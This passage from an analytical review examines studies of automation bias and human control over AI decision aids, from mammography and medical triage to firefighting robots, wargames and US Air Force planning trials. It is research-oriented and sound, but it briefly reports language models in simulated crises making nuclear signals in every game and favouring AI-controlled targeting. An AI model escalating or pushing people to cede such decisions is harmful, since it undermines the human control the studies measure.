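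The researchers tracked the readers' eyes, which might have shown whether the readers failed to see the cancers or saw and dismissed them. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an account of the published version, adds that each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (The earlier conference abstract reported the shorter fixations for false alarms instead.) AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* concludes that eye tracking explained the mechanism by showing that the readers' search had contracted. That seems too strong, because the changes are about 6 and 4 per cent, while detection fell by nearly half. Averages for a whole case also do not show whether anyone looked at the tumour. Some readers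 may have looked at it and decided that an unmarked area was probably harmless.

Readers may instead have become more reluctant to call women back, which would explain why they both found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent when they read the same cases without AI. The readings without AI always came first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of seeing the cases a second time. Giving half the readers the AI first would have solved this.

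*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with the same kind of tool. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The findings are compatible because a narrower search saves effort when the tumour is in an area the AI has marked but is dangerous when it is somewhere else. Whether patients gain overall depends on how many cancers the AI finds that people would have missed and how many it leads people to miss.

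### Advice on moral questions

Experimenters can plant a wrong answer when the task is to identify an aircraft or a tumour, but not when it is to answer a moral question. They can instead give opposite advice to randomly chosen groups. If the advice has no influence, the groups should reach the same judgments on average.

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested whether advice from ChatGPT changes people's moral judgments. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. The researchers showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans, then asked them to judge such a dilemma. People's judgments moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it. But when participants said what they would have thought on their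 own, their answers also leaned towards the advice.

People can be influenced without losing control, since a good argument ought to change minds. But these participants could not tell how far the argument had moved them, and another run of the same program might have moved them the other way. An officer who sincerely says "I made that decision myself" may be mistaken in the same way. Douer and Meyer's students judged their own influence better, but they had feedback after every item, which nobody can provide on a question of proportionality.

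The experiment used imaginary dilemmas and a chatbot that is now several generations old. A newer model that gives the same answer every time would not accidentally push users in opposite directions, but it could push them all in the same direction, which would be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than a model's answer deserves. The review describes this as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

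An army could adapt the method to targeting. All the officers would receive the same strike file, describing the target and the people nearby. Half would also read an AI summary that emphasised the military advantage, and the other half would read one that emphasised the risk to civilians. A large difference in approval rates between the two groups would show that the summary's emphasis partly determined the officers' moral judgements. Asking the officers afterwards what had persuaded them would show whether they were aware of its influence.

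### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Reminding people to check is the easiest remedy, but it did little in Skitka's second experiment. In a similar task, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A further group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

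Only the lesson about errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. The on-screen reminder had no effect, and nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the wider research in 2010, concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so Skitka's result is better evidence that training helps modestly than that it solves the problem.

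Adding a second person did not help either, as pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, much as a real colleague would have other duties. A second approver may therefore add little even when both people can see the original evidence.

Making people decide before they see the advice has better support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 participants test several designs that force people to think, including one that made them give their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than showing an explanation with each suggestion did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways round them. The aircraft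 experiments cannot show how much answering first helps, because every participant answered first.

Grading the image alone and then reconsidering it with AI also takes a radiologist more time. An agency with three caseworkers and 60 flags an hour would not have time to do this for every file, but it could require a first answer on a random sample and compare the results.

Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

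Dratsch suggests other remedies in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a report from the radiologists' society RSNA. Systems could show the probability of each output, users could learn how the system reasons, and hospitals could make doctors feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment tested none of these. The cadets' reaction to an uninformative description is a reason to be cautious about showing probabilities, which help only if they are accurate.

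Changing the AI may be easier than changing how readers behave. The eye-tracking team recommends that developers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. It also warns against showing more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although images that attract many marks may be harder to read anyway. The two recommendations conflict, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which the tool marks an area, which produces more marks.

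### When rejecting the advice costs nothing

In nearly all of these experiments, participants could reject the advice without consequences. No superior asked them to justify the decision, and no backlog of cases built up while they made it. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about review and about whether people trust their own judgment, but little about override. They cannot show how often officers approve a recommendation they can see is wrong because of the unequal blame that Amoroso and colleagues describe. Kahn and colleagues recognise a related gap. If an army's procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from individual bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

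Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A student earning course credit has less reason to check a gauge than a pilot with passengers, so the experiments may exaggerate carelessness. But people in a real emergency may depend more on the machine because of fear and fatigue, which a short session at a computer hardly reproduces. The sessions are also too short to show habits that form over months, or the loss of skill that some researchers expect among clinicians who rely on AI.

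The evidence that the machine was wrong was also unusually clear. The gauges in Skitka's experiment were always right, and the easier aircraft matched a printed guide. In targeting, a blurred image may contradict the software while a second source supports it, so an officer who follows the software may be acting reasonably.

For these reasons, the percentages are poor substitutes for the invented catch rates in the welfare example. Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over. If commanders reject a bad strike far more often when the screen shows the date of the footage, showing the date probably helps outside the laboratory too, even if the exact rates change. An army can check by running the same comparison with its own officers and software, on old cases whose outcome it knows. It would also have to make refusal as burdensome as it is in service, for example by requiring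 a written justification to a superior, and then see whether officers who had spotted the error still refused.

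## Simulations built to measure human control

In most of the experiments on review and override, each case stood alone, so misjudging one aircraft did not affect the next case. In a hospital or a command post, an early decision can use up resources that a later one needs. A simulation can reproduce this by having participants make a series of decisions as time passes and resources run out. Researchers can then change the team design, meaning the rule that divides tasks and authority between people and an AI system, and see how human control changes.

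Simulations that test human control need a way of measuring it. In *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose three measures and try them out in a simulated pandemic. The group works at TNO, and the simulation tests whether a human actually controls the decisions that TNO's moral risk analysis marks for human control.

### Three measures of control

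Subjective control is the feeling of being in control. People have it when they believe they have enough time and information to steer the team and are content with its decisions. Researchers measure it by asking them. Normative control is the power to make the team's decisions meet an outside authority's standards, such as medical guidelines or rules of engagement. Researchers measure it as the share of decisions that comply.

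Moral control is a person's power to make the team act on that person's own values. It matters most when the guidelines give no answer. For example, if they favour younger patients and fitter patients, a doctor choosing between a fit old patient and an unfit young one has to rely on personal judgment. Researchers measure moral control by comparing the team's decisions with values the person stated beforehand.

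A person can have one kind of control without the others. A caseworker may feel in control while approving suspensions that break the agency's rules, or may follow the rules even when they seem unjust. Each measure gives only indirect evidence of whether someone could review, reason about or override a recommendation, because it records something that might change if they could not.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

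The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to choose which Covid patients to treat. Twenty-one people with no medical background played the doctor. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant sent each one home, to a ward with six beds, or to an intensive care unit with three beds. A card showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family situation and profession. Patients could get worse or die while they waited.

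Everyone played the first round alone. They then played a round with each of three team designs, in random order:

- With advice, a software agent showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a placement, and the participant decided.
- With shared work, the participant and the agent divided the patients between them.
- With delegation, the agent placed every patient, following instructions based on the participant's values.

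The agent learned those values from a short questionnaire, given after the first round, about whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The agent gave each patient one to three points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four personal characteristics. A score of 3 or more meant intensive care, at least 2 but below 3 meant the ward, and below 2 meant home.

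The paper describes a participant who favours older people, women, married people and health workers. A married 62-year-old nurse with moderate symptoms and low fitness has a score of 2.6 and gets a ward bed. A single 28-year-old male librarian with the same symptoms and fitness has a score of 1.2 and goes home. This is prior control, because the participant decided the librarian's case by answering a questionnaire before the librarian arrived.

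To measure normative control, the researchers showed all 64 patient cards to a medical expert with more than 20 years' experience as an ambulance nurse. For each patient, the expert decided which placements would comply with the guidelines, without knowing how many beds were free.

### Results of the triage experiment

| | Alone | Advice | Shared work | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with guidelines | Lowest | Second highest | Highest | Not significantly different from alone |
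| Self-rated control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Moral load | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Match with personal values (−1 to +1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Overall, 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines, and the rate differed by team design (F(3,60) = 18.79, where a value near 1 would suggest no difference). The team designs did not differ significantly in self-rated control (χ²(3) = 6.17, p ≈ 0.10) or in participants' contentment when the researchers showed them four of the decisions again (χ²(3) = 3.74).

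Moral load, the burden of making morally difficult choices, did differ between conditions (χ²(3) = 9.44, p < 0.05) and was lowest with delegation. Participants liked delegation least and found it the least believable. In the simulation's simple health model, more patients survived with advice and with shared work than in the other two conditions.

Average scores on the moral-control measure were close to zero, and neither their distance from zero nor the differences between the designs were significant. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, arguing that asking people outright whether age should count does not make them think deeply about it.

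The scoring probably contributed too. With delegation, the agent applied the participant's stated values by formula, so a working measure should have detected them, yet the average was −0.14. The scoring counts sending a favoured patient home as a violation of the participant's values, even if the patient has mild symptoms and needs no bed, so the effect of symptoms can hide the effect of values. A better measure would compare patients who are medically alike, such as the nurse and the librarian.

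### Feeling in control

The participants' ratings of how in control they felt did not clearly reflect the changes in compliance, though a non-significant result from about 20 people does not prove that they felt equally in control throughout. An agency that asked its caseworkers whether they felt in control might likewise get the same answers before and after a redesign that led them to break its rules in many more decisions.

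The wording of the questionnaire may explain some of this. Participants rated four statements about keeping an overview, feeling time pressure, making appropriate decisions and distributing care well, but none about whether they could have changed a decision. Someone who watched the agent place all 16 patients could truthfully report little time pressure and a good distribution of care, and so appear to be in control. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with little or no control over the agent might still approve of how it distributed care. The ratings also did not capture doubts that participants shared with the experimenter, such as whether they had done the right thing.

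Compliance with guidelines is weak evidence of control for a different reason. A system can follow the rules without anyone controlling it, as van den Bosch and colleagues accept. People can also be in control and comply poorly. Compliance was lowest in the round that participants played alone, even though they made every decision themselves and no agent could have taken control from them. They may have lacked skill or practice, but they had authority over the outcome.

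Some violations may have reflected good judgment. A participant might put a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The expert would count this as a violation because he or she judged each card separately. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that participants planned ahead in this way, but the experiment could not show how often they did so or whether it helped.

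The comparison between designs also has two weaknesses. Participants always worked alone in the first round, so later improvement could be due to practice. Each condition also had its own set of 16 patients, the same for every participant. The researchers made the sets similar, but if the shared-work patients happened to be easier to fit into the available beds, that alone would have raised compliance. Rotating the sets between conditions would have removed this doubt.

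The experiment shows only that teams with advice or shared work complied more often, so the abstract goes too far when it says that these participants "were able to exercise more control". The paper also concludes that its measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs, but the significant differences it cites are in believability, engagement and moral load, which its method section treats separately from subjective control. It further claims that direct human control produces better compliance than a pre-instructed agent, which is true for people with advice or shared work but not for people working alone.

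The fall in moral load is easier to interpret. With delegation, participants had no placements left to decide, so they unsurprisingly felt less burdened. A fall would be more worrying among reviewers who still had to approve every case, because they might have stopped thinking about the people affected.

### Health professionals and advice from laypeople

TNO had already tried the three team designs on seven health professionals. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports that the professionals thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards. They rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

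The professionals took the agent's advice as confirmation when it matched their own view, and many changed their decision when it differed. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten people with no medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to place the patients as if beds were unlimited. The professionals still said they had adequate control and that their decisions fitted both the guidelines and their own values.

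This shows more directly than the questionnaire ratings how someone can feel in control while deferring. The professionals had the authority to reject the advice and enough expertise to question it, but they misunderstood where it came from. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how many decisions changed or whether the changes made them worse, so the interviews show that the professionals deferred but not how much harm it did.

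The agent also offered explanations, but the professionals seldom read them under time pressure. One professional, watching the agent make decisions on its own, said that reading one explanation meant missing decisions about three other patients. Afterwards, all of the professionals described the explanations as useful. A hospital that asked its staff whether they valued explanations could therefore conclude that the explanations helped them review decisions, even if hardly anyone was reading them.

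When the agent and a professional shared the work, each patient the agent placed could take a bed that the professional needed for someone else. This problem rarely arises when cases are independent, and it made most of the professionals feel they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. They liked being able to overrule the agent's division of the work, but some found it hard to keep an overview.

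With delegation, none of the professionals felt that the values they had set beforehand gave them control, even though some could see the agent following those values. They could not overrule its decisions and did not feel responsible for them. Wood, who argues that people can control a weapon entirely through limits set in advance, could fairly reply that control does not depend on feeling it. But some of the professionals also lost the motivation to supervise, which matters in any system that relies on someone watching. The experiment tested a weak form of prior control, since the professionals had answered only four multiple-choice questions, each of which could move a patient's score by just a quarter of a point.

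### Biased advice

*Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) examined whether reviewers would correct systematically unfair advice. Participants performed triage with an agent that gave either sound or biased advice. The results suggest that people may not have had enough control to correct the bias, though the researchers call the study exploratory. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the experiment, states more firmly that participants were not resilient to the bias. It also notes that the agent gave no explanations, which might have helped if participants had made time to read them.

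The form of the advice can also affect whether people adopt its bias. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged information about the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

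This fits the 2014 meta-analysis, in which people coped worst with breakdowns in automation that had been choosing actions for them. But an output that recommends nothing can still sway experts. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients from their records, then showed them an AI system's estimate. As in the aircraft experiments, the physicians had already formed a view before they saw the AI's output. According to LISAvienna, a life-science platform in Vienna, the AI shifted their estimates by about 30 per cent on average. This may have made some estimates more accurate, but in a real shortage of beds, a shift of that size could change who gets one.

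### Taking decisions back from a robot

An agent can also choose which decisions to leave to people. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested this with 72 participants, who each supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. Each robot searched a burning building with 14 offices. Whenever a difficult choice arose, the robot predicted how morally sensitive the choice was and either kept the decision or passed it to the participant, who could take over any decision the robot had kept.

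The predictions came from ratings by 54 people, using features that Rotterdam firefighters had helped to choose. For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source of the fire, M is 4.47.

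The less autonomous robot would leave this decision to the participant, because it handed over every decision above 3.5. The more autonomous robot handed the participant only decisions above 5.0, so it would make this one itself. People in the ratings survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at about 4.2, and Verhagen and colleagues used that figure as the point from which a human should decide. By that standard, the participant should take this decision back from the more autonomous robot.

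On average, participants took back only 27 per cent of the decisions they should have. Just 53 per cent noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over 71 per cent of its decisions and the other 19 per cent. A supervisor who does not realise that a robot is keeping more decisions has little reason to watch it more closely.

Verhagen and colleagues scored control on five components, each from 0 to 1:

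- how well participants felt able to exercise control, including whether they had an overview and enough time
- how much they knew about the situation, according to quizzes during the task
- how well they understood the robot, also according to quizzes
- how appropriately they took back or handed over decisions
- how far they understood their own moral responsibility

The overall score was the lowest of the five component scores, reflecting the idea that a person needs every part of control at once. A participant who scored 0.9 on four components but 0.4 on understanding the robot would get 0.4 overall.

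Control averaged 50.6 per cent with the less autonomous robot and 46.9 per cent with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference (F = 4.98, p < 0.05). The scoring may account for some of the gap. The more autonomous robot kept decisions between 4.2 and 5.0, which participants could fail to take back. The less autonomous robot passed those decisions on automatically, so participants could not make that mistake.

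The weakest component is more informative than the average. Understanding of the robot was the weakest component in 39 per cent of cases. Inappropriate or missed interventions determined the score in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1 per cent with the less autonomous one. Difficulty exercising control, including time pressure, determined it in 12 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and 26 per cent with the less autonomous one. Giving people more decisions therefore solved the problem of inappropriate or missed interventions but appears to have made control harder to exercise.

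This breakdown suggests which capacity to improve, but it depends on comparing very different scales. Half marks on a quiz may not represent the same amount of control as a middling answer on a questionnaire. Each score also covers a whole task of up to 15 minutes, so it cannot show when control failed during the task.

The researchers also varied what the robots explained. Some participants saw how much each feature contributed to the predicted sensitivity, some saw the possible consequences of each option, and some received no additional explanation. Those who saw consequences took back more decisions, especially the most sensitive ones when the robot was more autonomous. However, the association between explanations and interventions was weak (Cramér's V was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1), and explanations made no significant difference to the overall control score.

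The explanations in this experiment used images, which the health professionals in the triage study had asked for in place of text. But the researchers wrote the consequences in advance, knowing how the simulation worked. A real robot would have to predict them, and a confident but wrong prediction could mislead the person supervising it.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more robot autonomy. Participants agreed more with the less autonomous robot's division of decisions and rated it as more ethical, but the direct evidence of preference is weaker. Of the 38 people who noticed a difference between the robots, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, which is less than a third of all participants.

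### When the robot is out of sight

The eight soldiers in TNO's virtual-reality trial could not always see what their robots were doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that soldiers said not knowing this "hampered" their experience of control. Even when a robot was in view, they found it hard to be sure it was not hostile.

Some also objected that approving many of the robot's activities to gain control would mean extra work. In response, TNO required the design to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and activities while limiting communication. These requirements partly conflict because every update takes attention, although a map showing the robot's position would take less than a stream of approval requests.

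The soldiers' unease was useful because someone who knows that the robot is out of sight can call it back or wait. The health professionals who misunderstood the source of their advice had no such warning. But the trial collected impressions, and van Diggelen and colleagues do not report separate control scores for robots in and out of sight. The soldiers' comments suggest that missing information is a likely cause of weak control, which a controlled comparison could test.

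### Changing one step at a time

None of these studies raised the tempo or hid information at one step at a time to find where control is lost. The triage designs changed who decided, what the screen showed and how much work the participant had all at once, so any of these could explain a difference between them. Patients arrived quickly in every round, with no slower pace for comparison. The biased-agent experiment varied the advice, and the firefighting experiment varied explanations separately from autonomy. These two come closest to such a test, but neither varied the tempo.

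The triage simulation could do this with a few changes. A tester would use the advice design, put some known mistakes among the agent's recommendations, and begin at a pace slow enough for participants to catch most of them. The tester would then shorten the time for approving each placement and leave everything else alone. In another round, the original pace would return, but the screen would hide the measurements behind the agent's label for the severity of each patient's symptoms. A final round would combine the two changes. The results might look like this, with all figures invented:

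| Time to approve | Measurements | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Shown | 80% | 90% |
| 20 seconds | Shown | 75% | 90% |
| 60 seconds | Hidden | 35% | 90% |
| 20 seconds | Hidden | 30% | 90% |

Hiding the measurements reduces rejections of wrong advice by 45 percentage points, while shortening the time reduces them by only five, so the approver mainly lacks evidence. If rejections fell sharply only when the tester made both changes, participants could probably make up for missing evidence when they had time, perhaps by asking a colleague.

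The tester could then try 50, 40 and 30 seconds to find where performance starts to fall. That would give a measured value for t, the time a proper review takes, in the formula for how many reviewers a chain needs. To avoid the doubts about the original experiment, participants should go through the conditions in different orders, and each set of patients should appear in every condition.

Testing override requires a separate change to the simulation, because a participant may spot a mistake after the patient has moved. The simulation could let participants report an error at any time while varying how long they have to reverse a placement. If participants report most errors within 15 seconds but can reverse a placement only in the first 10, they can review the advice but can't override it in time.

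Participants' ratings of their own control would be a useful comparison. The most dangerous condition would be one in which they reject far fewer mistakes but feel just as much in control, because people working under it would have no reason to report a problem.

Comparing several steps would also require more people in the simulation. The triage and firefighting studies each paired one person with one agent, so they covered only part of a decision chain. The triage software allows larger teams. One participant could assess the severity of symptoms and another could assign the beds, and the tester could hide the same measurement from each in turn. If errors go uncorrected much more often when the measurement is hidden from the first person, the chain depends on that person's review, even though the second makes the final decision.

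## Wargames, field trials and tests before use

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people take on roles, make decisions in turns and face the consequences. Several people share the work, so one person can pass a mistake on to another. They hold ranks, so a junior officer who doubts the software has to tell a superior. An opponent reacts to their decisions, and the crisis develops as they play. Wargames can therefore test whether people override bad advice under social pressure, which laboratory experiments, such as those in which students watch gauges, have mostly left out.

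Traditional wargames are hard to learn from because so much happens at once. Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and the shock contributed to a change in US policy. But a single game cannot show which decision or piece of information led to the exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, recommends experimental wargames, in which researchers simplify the rules, change one thing, such as whether a team has AI support, and run the game dozens or hundreds of times. These games are less realistic, since a game short enough to repeat a hundred times will probably have fewer ranks and less friction than a real headquarters.

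CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival power's AI, so the games addressed a different question from how players handle advice from their own AI.

### Teams with an AI adviser

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a planning game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI, because of what they had seen in earlier games. When the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan from Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The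 team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The team found the fault, so a headquarters with a day to plan would have kept control, but one with 20 minutes would have approved the plan before anybody noticed. The player's remark points to a separate weakness in acting on a fault the team already knew about. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they describe no team that planned the same operation without AI. People also get attached to first plans written by humans, so the game cannot show how much of the delay the AI caused.

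In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training drafted a US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they were able to depart from its advice. But neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about the unprecedented, but one omission by GPT-4o, which the strategists also made, is weak evidence for such a general claim. Tests that plant wrong recommendations and count how often people reject them would not detect this kind of omission, because they don't reveal options that nobody raised. To find missing options, a tester could ask players to list their own before they see the AI's.

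Short checks can catch errors in an AI's output. In an AI-assisted game described in Small Wars Journal, officers paused for 60 to 90 seconds to question the AI's results and corrected its loss estimates when these were too optimistic. They had tables of missile effects to check against. However, these corrections don't show what share of the overly optimistic estimates the officers caught.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot game in which an AI assistant was good at teaching but weak at accurate execution. Players could easily trust such an assistant too much, because they hear its clear explanations before they see its mistakes.

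Correcting an AI adviser is harder when there are two. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) put 26 video-game players in command of a simulated carrier group. One AI adviser recommended how many of five aircraft should defend the carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy carrier. Players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each decision. Each aircraft could fly only once, for at most two minutes, so the effects of a bad decision might appear only several turns later.

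Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the loss. They tended to blame one adviser and to revise decisions that had little to do with the result. If caseworkers and officers do the same, they could learn from feedback after the event to distrust the wrong tool. However, the badly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bad advice from that of an easy opponent. Players also faced a scripted enemy and had no colleagues or superiors.

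### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared human teams with language models but gave no team an AI adviser. They recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and its crew well or poorly trained. In the second move, whatever the team had advised, the president had used the weapon and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The teams then planned a response to China, which wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

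China's posture affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. Setting rules for a weapon is a form of prior control, and people exercising it well would presumably set stricter rules for an inaccurate weapon and an untrained crew. With only about 24 teams on each side of each comparison, the game could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is less reassuring than the one for the West Point cadets, who did respond to a description of how well an adviser had been tested.

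The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions.

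These models are several generations old, so their particular preferences are a poor guide to those of current models. Their lack of disagreement illustrates a risk that may last longer, which is that an officer reading a simulated staff discussion may mistake one model's output for several independent opinions.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human council and an AI council separately faced the same human team playing China. Such comparisons can show that an AI would give different advice than people would, but not whether people would catch its bad advice.

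### Games without people

When models play each other, no human is there to exercise control. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude, GPT and Gemini models play out nuclear crises. The models played 21 games over 329 turns, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and at least one side made nuclear signals in every game. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) objects that such work offers little insight into nuclear crises that humans control. The objection is correct, and Payne does not propose letting models make nuclear decisions. But the games help testers learn what sort of advice a model might give, which they need to know before planting realistic errors in a test.

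How an AI behaves in a wargame depends heavily on how researchers set up the game. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a November 2025 game in which 15 NATO attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT playing Russia. The AI never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes its caution partly to instructions that penalised escalation and partly to the tendencies of off-the-shelf models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) argues that the origin of escalation in AI games is still unknown.

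The NATO game assessed the AI as an opponent, but an AI opponent could also make tests of human control cheaper, because many teams could face it without experts to play the enemy. Some participants said its quick replies kept them under constant pressure. However, it escalated in small, measured steps, and a team that copes with steady pressure may lose control when several urgent decisions arrive at once. A tester would therefore have to script some sudden crises.

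### The US Air Force's trials of planning aids

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning aids in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Company and military programmers build the tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, try them in simulated operations. In the first trial the tools made a command staff's decisions about seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A larger trial in 2026, called MASH, linked several tools.

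| Trial | Task | People without AI | With AI | Bad options that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, some not viable | Not reported |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | Not reported |
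| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked planning tasks | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time, by one officer's account | Not reported |

Accounts of DASH 2 differ in emphasis. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude telling reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts can be true if people made as many errors. The AI's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a hurried officer could easily miss them.

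Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing 6,000 options for one minute each would take 100 hours. An officer needs only one good plan and may look at just the top few, but then the ranking largely determines which plan is chosen. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If officers had accepted that tool's first recommendation each time without checking, up to three in ten of their plans might have been invalid.

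The DASH 3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best AI tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had put the crews under stress and chosen problems outside their normal training. Everyone had about 20 pages of new material to absorb, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned and translated all of it for the software beforehand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

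The caveats help explain why the crews' own plans were viable less than half the time, but they also raise a question about control. Crews working on problems they did not know well may also have struggled to judge the AI's plans, though recognising a bad plan can be easier than writing a good one. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that trust in the tools grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point, but more trust is an improvement only if people still find what is wrong with the rest.

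MASH came closer to a full decision chain. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the capabilities for doing it, and a third built a course of action around them. Tools from different companies passed their results to one another. If each of the three were right 90 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. An officer who saw a bad plan at the end might also blame the wrong tool, as the players in the naval game did.

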